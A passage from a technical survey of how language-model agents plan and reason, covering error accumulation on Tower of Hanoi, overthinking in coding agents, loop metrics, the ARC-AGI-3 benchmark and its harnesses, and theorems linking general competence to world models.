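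Small errors that add up can explain the sudden collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets 99.5% of moves right, with independent errors, would solve 53% of puzzles with seven disks, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and under 1% with ten. Raju and Netrapalli tested this explanation by asking models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly relabelled disks, which made memorised solutions useless. Accuracy still collapsed, and the decline fitted their formula for accumulating errors. Accumulating errors can't explain the failures on River Crossing, where Claude typically went wrong by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles.

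The thresholds they found describe the models of early 2025. In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro handled River Crossing far more reliably than four other models, though success on most of their nine puzzles still fell sharply at the harder levels. According to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles in each of three difficult sets that April. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the first 50 extreme Sudokus, 26% of the hard mazes and all of the hard Snowflake puzzles. It wrote about 51,000 tokens per Sudoku, and 14 of its 23 Sudoku failures ran into the output limit, so Lawsen's objection fits these failures better than the original ones.

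### The same puzzle with feedback after every move

An agent that reasons between actions should catch mistakes such as an illegal move at step 40. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. The game blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and the model could read the whole history of its attempt.

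The agents' performance collapsed at fewer disks than when the same models wrote out the entire solution. The agents kept returning to earlier positions. With eight disks, when an agent did this, it repeated a continuation it had already tried from that position about 40% of the time.

With feedback, the agent no longer needed to track the position, but it still had to choose among the legal moves. The models may also have memorised the full solution as text, which is easier to recite from the start than to resume from the middle. Su and colleagues used the versions without extended thinking and ran each setting only once, so the result may not apply to reasoning models. It does show that an accurate observation on every turn isn't enough to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues' system did solve it one move at a time, but they had supplied the strategy and hidden most of the history.

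### Overthinking in coding agents

The best-known study of wasted reasoning in agents is by Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*. They collected 4,018 traces from 19 models that were trying to fix bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback, and describe three forms of it:

- Analysis paralysis, in which the agent makes elaborate plans but carries out little of them.
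- Rogue actions, in which the agent meets an error and then sends several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- Premature disengagement, in which the agent stops because it predicts that its fix works, or that no fix will, and doesn't check.

Whether an agent should send several actions at once depends on how well it can predict their results. Shu and colleagues let their Sokoban agent do this, and it learned to plan ahead. Someone editing unfamiliar code has much less information for predicting what a series of actions will do.

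Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each trace from 0 (the agent always interacts with the environment) to 10 (the agent relies completely on its own reasoning). Its input didn't include whether the fix had worked. To check the scores, four experts rated 20 randomly chosen traces. Their ratings correlated strongly with Claude's, but 20 traces is a very small sample for a comparison of 19 models.

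The judge's instructions also leave out half of the definition. In one of their examples, an agent applies the same failed fix three times in a row and gets a score of 0 because it waits for a result each time. The score therefore measures whether an agent waits for feedback and depends very little on whether the agent uses it.

Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average and other models 2.2. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 points lower among the others. But these figures compare different models, so model size may explain part of the association. In the two families that Cuadron and colleagues tested at several sizes, smaller models tended to score higher, and small models also fix fewer bugs for many other reasons.

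Differences between tasks can create the same pattern within one model. Suppose an agent fixes 70% of easy bugs and 10% of hard ones, however long it plans. It plans at length on 80% of the hard bugs and 20% of the easy ones. If half of the bugs are hard, it will succeed on 22% of the attempts with long planning and 58% of the others, even though the length of planning has no effect.

The word "overthinking" is also misleading for o1. OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought, so the judge could see only what o1 did and said. o1 scored slightly higher for overthinking at low reasoning effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43). Cuadron and colleagues conclude that more thinking may reduce the behaviour they measured.

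### What the score was worth in dollars

Cuadron and colleagues also used the score to choose between attempts. They ran o1 several times at low effort and kept the attempt with the lowest score.

| o1 setting | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, one attempt | 21.0% | $400 |
| Low effort, better-scoring of two attempts | 27.3% | $800 |
| Low effort, best-scoring of three attempts | 30.3% | $1,200 |
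| High effort, one attempt | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Two cheap attempts cost $800, 57% of the price of one expensive attempt, and came within two points of its score. The $800 excludes the cost of having the judge read them.

This result is better evidence than the correlation between models, because both attempts come from the same model working on the same bug. If the score were uninformative, using it to choose between them would have left the success rate at about 21%, so the score does predict failure. That may be because an agent that quits without applying a fix gets a high score and is certain to fail. A simple rule that discards unfinished attempts might therefore have achieved some of the same gain.

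Changing the tool-call format made a larger difference than any selection. With its built-in format, o1 at high effort fixed 47.7% of the bugs instead of 29.1%, and its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Some of what looked like a preference for thinking over acting may have been trouble with the harness's format for actions. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains everything, because the same change raised o1's score on the multi-turn part of BFCL only from 36% to 41%.

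Paired runs give more direct examples of thinking that replaces a needed action. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes questions that a model answered correctly without thinking and wrongly with it. In one case the model did a calculation in its chain of thought, got it wrong and never ran the code tool. In another it reasoned that it couldn't access an online document and gave up without searching. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate a problem, so the cases don't show how common it is.

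### Longer runs and harder bugs

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), a larger study of coding agents, shows how much task difficulty can distort such comparisons. It analysed 9,374 traces from 19 agents, including some built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All the agents attempted the same 500 SWE-bench Verified bugs, so the researchers could compare the traces in two ways.

Failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. This isn't good evidence on its own that long runs are wasteful, because much of the difference arises from harder bugs leading to both longer runs and more failures. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same bug, the successful ones took more steps on average (44.0 against 39.6). This held for 263 of the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others didn't.

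The reversed result doesn't show that longer runs help either, because it compares different agents on the same bug, and stronger agents may work more thoroughly. Each agent attempted each bug only once, so no agent has both a long and a short run on the same bug to compare. An experiment that changes the amount of thinking or the number of turns avoids both problems.

The order of an agent's actions predicted its success better than their number did. Agents that read more code before their first edit fixed more bugs, and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing fixed fewer. Agents that tested more also tended to do better, but an agent built on ByteDance's Doubao model fixed 78.5% of the bugs while spending 0.1% of its steps on testing. These comparisons are again between agents of very different strength.

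Feedback also has to reveal the mistake. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 bugs that no agent fixed, although each needed changes to at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten cases, but it usually treated a symptom instead of the cause. In one case, the plotting library matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time it saved and reloaded the figure on certain screens. The agent rewrote the display code in four files, but the real fix took three lines in the code that saves the figure. The agents' patches ran and passed the agents' own tests, so the agents saw no reason to reconsider.

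Newer agents seem to fail in a similar way. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examines 1,794 traces from seven frontier models working at the command line. Most failures came from gaps or errors in what the agent knew or believed. They typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Obvious repetition has become rarer. In *RepoLaunch* (2026), coding agents using recent models alternated between editing and hitting an error in under 4% of failures. The figure for GPT-4 was 23.4% in an earlier study with different tasks.

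Agents can also disengage prematurely when they plan too little. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model failed mainly because it never found the right file. When the researchers removed planning from its harness, the share of its failures that came at this file-finding stage rose from 56% to 74%, apparently because the model stopped too soon.

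The strongest current models waste less thought partly because they adjust it to the task. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. GPT-6 Astra did best, using 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32%. GPT-6 Astra thought 2.3 times as much on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest. Three weaker models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, thought almost equally long on both.

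### Loops and learning from errors

The overthinking score ignores repetition, which is one of the main things *TIDE* (2026) measures. *TIDE* treats each attempt as a path through the states of an environment. A cycle is a stretch of the path that returns to the state where it began. It may be useful, for example when an agent backs out of a dead end, but if the agent immediately repeats the same cycle, the repeat counts as a loop. The loop ratio is the share of all actions spent in loops. An agent that steps left, right, left and right has a loop ratio of 0.5, whereas the scaled reward that Shu and colleagues used would count all four steps as effective.

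*TIDE* also measures how early an agent succeeds. If $P_t$ is the share of tasks solved within $t$ turns and $n$ is the turn limit, the measure is the average height of this curve, with the two end points counted at half weight:

$$\text{AUV} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}P_0 + P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}P_n\right).$$

With a limit of ten turns, an agent that solves every task on turn 2 scores 0.85, and one that solves them all on turn 9 scores 0.15. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of tasks, but Gemini scored higher (0.629 against 0.590) because it solved them in fewer turns. The score counts turns, not tokens, so an agent can raise it by thinking for much longer before each action.

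The next table compares the instruction-following and thinking versions of two Qwen3 models. All figures are percentages.

| Environment | 4B, tasks solved | 4B, actions in loops | 30B, tasks solved | 30B, actions in loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40.0 → 77.0 | 15.8 → 28.5 | 64.0 → 98.0 | 1.0 → 2.0 |
| FrozenLake | 59.0 → 91.0 | 32.0 → 9.8 | 61.0 → 93.0 | 37.7 → 5.3 |
| Sudoku | 29.0 → 55.0 | 22.5 → 34.3 | 77.0 → 95.0 | 4.2 → 2.2 |
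| ALFWorld | 52.1 → 57.1 | 0.3 → 4.4 | 62.1 → 66.4 | 0.5 → 1.3 |
| WebShop | 15.0 → 12.2 | 36.7 → 4.5 | 20.8 → 21.0 | 5.7 → 0.7 |

The thinking versions did far better in the first three environments, where an agent can in principle work out the solution without feedback. In ALFWorld and WebShop, where the agent has to find information, they did only slightly better or slightly worse. The theory predicts this pattern, but Alibaba trained the versions separately, so thinking may not be the only difference between them.

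The researchers found that tasks with many loops had low AUV scores, and concluded that an agent must avoid loops to do well. The results in the table suggest a weaker link. The smaller thinking model spent more of its actions in loops on Blocksworld and Sudoku than the version without thinking, yet it solved almost twice as many tasks. On WebShop, its loops nearly disappeared but its success rate fell. Some of the link also arises automatically, because a successful agent stops, while a failing one has more turns in which to repeat itself. The strongest models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, hardly ever looped.

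In another test, the researchers hid the history of the attempt, leaving the agent only the task and the current observation. This removed old actions and observations as well as old thoughts, whereas the ablations of retained reasoning removed only the thoughts. Several models did better on FrozenLake without the history. When the current observation shows everything, a record of earlier mistakes may mainly lead the agent to repeat them, as happened with the Tower of Hanoi players.

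### Fixed pipelines and interactive agents

If agents often ignore feedback, a developer might do better not to let them choose their actions. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. Its software prompts a model to identify the files that probably contain the bug, then the functions and lines, and then to write several possible patches. The software tests the patches and picks one by a vote. The model never uses a result to choose its next action. This pipeline fixed 32% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, at about $0.70 per bug.

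*Kimi-Dev* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes closer to a comparison within one model. Its 72-billion-parameter model, trained for a pipeline of this kind, fixed 60.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. After fine-tuning on about 5,000 recorded agent runs, the model fixed 48.6% as an interactive agent.

Interaction is only one of the differences behind that 12-point gap. The pipeline could generate up to 40 patches and 40 tests per bug and use the tests to choose a patch, while the agent was scored on a single attempt. The developers had used RL to improve the model's patches and tests for the pipeline, but trained it as an agent only by imitation. The pipeline also had the model locate the bug before repairing it, whereas an agent has to decide to do this itself. The pipeline runs the tests, so it too uses feedback from the environment, but the software, not the model, acts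 on the results.

Interactive agents have since reached higher scores on the same benchmark. The best agent in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, built on Claude Opus 4.5, fixed 79.2% of the bugs and spent 39% of its steps on testing. The Doubao agent scored within a point of it with almost no testing, so a strong enough model can apparently write correct patches without testing them first. Both agents still read the code, which contains the information about the bug.

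## ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it

In the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, whereas a coding agent can usually read the program it has to repair. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language models scored below 1%. By December, one had scored 100%. Much of the rise came from better models, but the same model could also score at least 30 points higher when the software around it kept more of its earlier work.

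### The games and the scoring

In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last action, and nothing changes until it acts. Each game is a series of levels, and later levels combine what the agent should have learned from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge helps as little as possible. The agent is told that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

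ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two private sets of 55 games each. The foundation tests companies' models on the semi-private set and keeps the other private set for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so scores on public and private games aren't comparable.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. If people take $h_l$ actions to complete level $l$ and the agent takes $a_l$, the level score is

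$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

An agent that completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels gets the game score

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels. An agent completes the first in 10 actions, as people do. It takes 25 actions on the second, where people take 20, and 60 on the third, where people take 30. It never finishes the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.64 and 0.25, so its score for the game is

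$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.64 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} \approx 20\%.$$

The agent completed three of the five levels. Early levels carry little weight in the score, so even a very fast agent could have scored at most 6/15, or 40%, for those three. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets only a quarter of the credit. In its own tests, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

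ARC-AGI-3 scores count only actions in the game, so a model can think for 100 tokens or 100,000 before a move without a penalty. The benchmark therefore measures how much interaction an agent needs, whereas most comparisons at equal compute measure how much text it generates.

The human baseline is also better than the average tester's performance. Ten members of the public tried each game once, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. $h_l$ is the median among only those who completed the level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

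### Why the agent has to move before it can plan

The first frame of a game might show a blue square, a red square and a wall with a gap. Pressing the first key might move the blue square, rotate the wall or swap the two colours. The goal might be to reach the red square or to avoid it. A model can list these possibilities by thinking, but it can't tell from the frame which are true, so a complete plan written at this point could succeed only by luck. The foundation calculated that random play wins the first level of one game once in 355 attempts. For later levels, it required that up to a million random steps produce no win.

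One press of the key may rule out most of the possibilities. The games are deterministic, so once the agent knows the rules that matter, it can plan the rest of the level as it would on a visible Sokoban board, and thinking can save actions. Suppose the shortest solution takes 20 actions and people take another 10 to find out how the level works, so that $h_l = 30$. An agent scores 25% if it explores for 10 actions and then takes 50 to carry out a poor plan, or if it explores clumsily for 40 actions and then follows the shortest solution. Thinking can help with exploration too, because the agent can work out which key to try next. A new level may then introduce another rule, and the agent has to explore again.

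A single-pass planner has almost no chance on ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmark can't fairly compare single-pass planning with interleaved planning. It can measure how well an agent infers rules from observations, and how much the agent gains by thinking between observations.

### From under 1% to 100%

The scores below are percentages on the semi-private games. They come from the foundation's launch paper, ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal's (2026) account of the 4 December results in *ARC Prize 2026*.

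| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The standard harness, which is the same for every company, deletes the model's hidden reasoning after each action but lets the model carry forward notes it writes to itself. The provider's harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning and uses the company's own method of summarising long conversations. In its list, ARC Prize doesn't name the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the provider's, since the model scored 81.2% with the standard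 one.

With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a very large rise for models released less than two months apart. News reports often compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but those two scores come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays from these two earlier models, which both scored below half a percent. It describes three kinds of failure. In one, the agent correctly identifies the effect of a single action but builds it into a wrong theory of the whole game.

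Being able to infer a rule from examples is evidently not enough to do well on ARC-AGI-3. In the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. It gets all the examples at the start and never has to act. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to produce its own examples, choose a goal and remember what it has found. Part of the gap between GPT-5.6's scores on the two benchmarks came from the harness.

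### OpenAI's two settings

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, though the model could still read its past moves and the brief notes that accompanied them.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the context grew beyond 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the context holds at most 42 grids. A game can run to hundreds of frames, so late in a long game an agent no longer has the frames from which it worked out the controls.

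OpenAI reran the 25 public games with the model at maximum reasoning effort and made two changes. It kept the model's reasoning, and when the context filled up, it replaced the older part with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Official harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning after each action | Deleted | Retained |
| When the context is full | Oldest messages dropped | Summarised |
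| Context limit | 175,000 characters | 175,000 tokens |
| Score | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Text generated | About six times as much | – |

The difference in limits matters little because the text is almost all grids, which OpenAI's models tokenise at about one token per character. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

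A gain of 25 points across 25 games amounts to full marks on about six more games. The model also got further while generating far less text, which suggests that under the official harness it spent most of its thinking on working out the game again. OpenAI also saw in the replays that the model thought for less time before each action once it could read its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI doesn't score the two settings separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from retained reasoning and how much from the summaries. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so some of the deficit may come from the unfamiliar format, as in MiniMax's ablation.

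The result also led to an unfair comparison. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had just scored 30.2%, below OpenAI's 38.3%, but on the harder semi-private games and with the official harness. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, told the site that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he considered this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

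ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it gives a model everything it needs to solve the games and lets the model decide what to write down. It also argues that a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds that people and models received identical information. But people remember their earlier thinking between moves, while the standard harness deletes the model's earlier reasoning, so the provider's harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people.

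### More thinking for less money

OpenAI lets developers set how much GPT-6 Astra reasons, and ARC Prize tested six settings with both harnesses. The prices cover the whole semi-private set.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Price | Provider's harness | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
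| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the provider's harness, every increase in effort made the run cheaper. The most likely reason is that an agent that thinks more takes fewer actions. Each action requires another call to the model, which has to read at least one new grid of about 4,000 tokens along with its earlier context. A few hundred tokens of thought can therefore easily lower the total cost if they save one action.

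ARC Prize publishes action counts only for maximum effort, so this explanation is based on the prices. At that setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The scores with the provider's harness can't show such reductions, because the formula gives the same score to any agent that needs less than about 87% of the human number of actions, and because all six scores are close to the maximum.

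In the standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the price. Part of the saving must come from fewer failures, because an agent that can't solve a level keeps playing until it reaches the action limit. Failures affect the price much less in the provider's harness, where the agent solved nearly everything at every effort setting.

These results favour long thoughts between actions more clearly than the experiments with forced thinking on websites and software bugs did. ARC-AGI-3 games suit thinking better because their rules are few and fixed, so a rule that explains one move can be used to predict many later ones. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally carries out a solution about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to still need many more actions than people,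 even when they won.

In the table's standard-harness results, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning works through the game in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward, while a model on low effort does so in hidden reasoning, which the harness deletes. ARC Prize offers no explanation, and nobody has tested this one.

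The provider's harness also helped a surprising amount when reasoning was off, raising the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. A model that does no hidden reasoning has none to retain, so most of that gain must have come from something else the harness preserves, perhaps the fuller record of the game or the summaries. The gap between the two harnesses therefore can't be attributed to retained reasoning alone.

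An agent that takes few actions can still be expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra's best run, at high effort, cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Maps of states and programs of rules

An agent can also keep what it learns outside the model. The simplest way is to build a graph of the frames it has seen, linked by the actions that led from one to another. Blind Squirrel, a system built on such a graph, came second in a preview competition in the summer of 2025 with 6.7%. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.6% with a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the frame. Both systems searched as widely as they could for a winning position. The competition used only three hidden games, so these scores can't be compared with those of the language models.

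A map prevents an agent from trying the same thing twice, but it covers only positions the agent has already visited. In a game like Sokoban, a player and one box on an open area of 10 by 10 cells can be arranged in 100 × 99 = 9,900 ways. With four keys, the full map has 39,600 arrows, one for each key in each arrangement. Four short rules about walking and pushing give the result of every key press, even in arrangements the agent has never seen. A map can also mislead when a game has hidden state, such as a counter, because two positions may look identical but respond differently to the same key.

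Several newer systems write down the rules themselves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, introduces Schema, in which the model describes the game's mechanism as a program. The harness tests the program against the record of past moves, and the model uses the program to plan before acting. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.4% on the public games, compared with 13.3% for the same model with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 99%.

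Those figures are somewhat inflated. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. They also used the public games, which anyone designing a harness can study. The foundation warns that such systems may not generalise to unfamiliar games. In its own tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

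Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model reached 100% inside AVO, an agent system from NVIDIA. The 30% score is from the semi-private games, so if NVIDIA tested on the public ones, AVO itself added less than 70 points.

The 2026 competition tested entries on hidden games, with limited hardware and no internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.6%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.6% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card. Its agents test a hypothesis with a short batch of actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files. When the context fills up, a later context can start from these files. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together, so the contribution of the files is unknown.

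GPT-6 Astra does something similar without a special harness. In the notes it carries forward, it invented a compact notation for each game. For example, "9−=(39,4)" recorded where to click to shorten one mechanism. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols and one to compare its predictions with what it observed. ARC Prize treats such runs as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers didn't even have a notepad.

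### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

At each turn, the agent samples its next thought and action from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid C_t)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $C_t$ is the context, including any notes or files it has read. Zeng and colleagues' harness leaves the weights unchanged, and Frieder's system trains no weights on the test games, so everything the agent learns about a particular game is in its context and files. This is why changing the harness can change a score so much, as deleting part of $C_t$ deletes part of what the agent has learned.

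Shu and colleagues say a model has internalised Sokoban when its weights $\theta$ have changed in a way that helps it even without a record of earlier play. An ARC-AGI-3 agent hasn't met that standard. This could be tested by running the agent twice on the same game, once with its old notes and once with an empty context. If the rules are only in the notes, the agent should have to explore again without them.

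Training still matters, because any general skill the agent has at exploring and forming hypotheses is stored in its weights. It is unclear where the newest models got that skill. The foundation suspects that companies' models were trained on material like its earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code linking numbers to colours in ARC puzzles, although the prompt never mentioned it. Private games with new mechanics make memorised solutions useless, but a company could still train a model on thousands of similar games. The model could learn, for example, that coloured blocks often act as switches, so it would need fewer actions to confirm this in a new game.

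A high score also doesn't show how accurate the agent's rules are. An agent needs to be right only about the situations on its path to the goal, and it can correct a wrong prediction after seeing the next frame. GPT-6 Astra's program for the guarded maze checked its predictions against observations, but ARC Prize doesn't report how often the two matched.

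## Direct tests of whether agents model their environment

Game scores such as those on ARC-AGI-3 are weak evidence of how well an agent predicts the results of its actions, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 look at prediction more directly. Training can make a language model much better at these predictions, but it is less clear that better prediction is the reason the model acts better.

### Three kinds of evidence

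To test whether a model that has practised Sokoban over multiple turns now has a world model of the game, a researcher could remove the feedback and see whether the model still solves puzzles. WMAct's single-turn scores are evidence of this kind, but good habits could also explain them without a world model.

A more direct test is to ask the model what a given move will do. The test should include foolish moves, such as pushing a box into a corner. A model that plays well rarely makes such moves, so habit won't help it predict their results. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model makes these predictions while it plays.

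Researchers can also look inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from those numbers, such as whether a square contains a box. If the probe works on new boards, the activations contain that fact. In Sokoban the prompt already includes the current board, so finding it in the activations is only weak evidence that the model simulates its environment. Finding the board as it will look after three moves that the model has planned but not written out would be stronger evidence. The model might still not use this information, so researchers overwrite the activations with those for a different board and check whether the model's next move changes to suit it.

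These kinds of evidence can conflict. When Che and colleagues trained a model to predict the wrong observations, its predictions got worse, but it solved about three times as many household tasks as before.

### What competence at many goals implies

Success with feedback is weak evidence of a world model when the agent pursues only one goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that such success is much stronger evidence when the agent can pursue many goals.

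Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P$, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent:

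$$P(\text{success}) \geq (1-\delta)\,P_{\max}(\text{success}).$$

Under these assumptions, anyone who knows the agent's choices can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.30 for goals with 5 sub-goals and 0.085 for goals with 50. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate ($\delta = 0.9$), the error is at most 0.26 with 50 sub-goals and 0.08 with 500. Even an agent that often fails therefore needs accurate knowledge to achieve such a rate on long goals. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the permitted error with 50 sub-goals and $\delta = 0.1$ is nearly seven times that probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about the transition.

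Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals whose two options conflict. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with unknown probability. The agent can press key A and then aim for the lamp to light at most $r$ times in 10 button presses, or press key B and then aim for it to light more than $r$ times. Its choice of key shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If the true probability is 0.8, the best agent chooses B when $r$ is 7, which gives it a 68% chance of success, and A when $r$ is 8, which gives it 62%. This switch indicates a probability of about 0.8. More button presses would give a more precise estimate, which is why the error shrinks as $n$ grows.

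The theorem requires an agent's failure rate to be below 100% for every achievable goal. In an environment without chance, such as a maze game, an agent that always makes the same choices either achieves a goal every time or never does, so it meets this requirement only if it achieves every achievable goal. The error limit is then zero, but in such an environment the theorem applies only to agents that never fail.

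A second theorem covers agents that care only about the state immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent whose choices are optimal whatever the value of a given transition probability, so nobody can learn that probability from its behaviour. An agent that acts one step at a time, with a new observation after every action, can still pursue a goal 50 steps away. The first theorem applies to such an agent if it meets the other conditions.

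They also tested the method on small agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's main assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities was low and fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't establish that any particular language-model agent has a world model. Sokoban training rewards one goal, and success at it doesn't show that the agent could achieve thousands of others, including artificial ones like the lamp bet. Websites and ARC-AGI-3 games hide part of their state, which the proof doesn't allow. Sokoban's state is visible, but the proof also requires that the agent can return to any earlier state, and a box pushed into a corner can never get out. The proof also assumes that the agent always makes the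 same choice in the same situation, whereas language models usually sample their actions.

An agent that met every condition might still have its knowledge of the environment in its instructions or notes, because the theorem concerns how the agent chooses, not where the information is stored. The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. It gives no reason to prefer either way of training, since a model that became equally competent by writing entire plans would meet the same conditions. But the either-or method needs only an agent's choices, so researchers could try it on a language model without access to its weights.

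### Learning from the results of alternative actions

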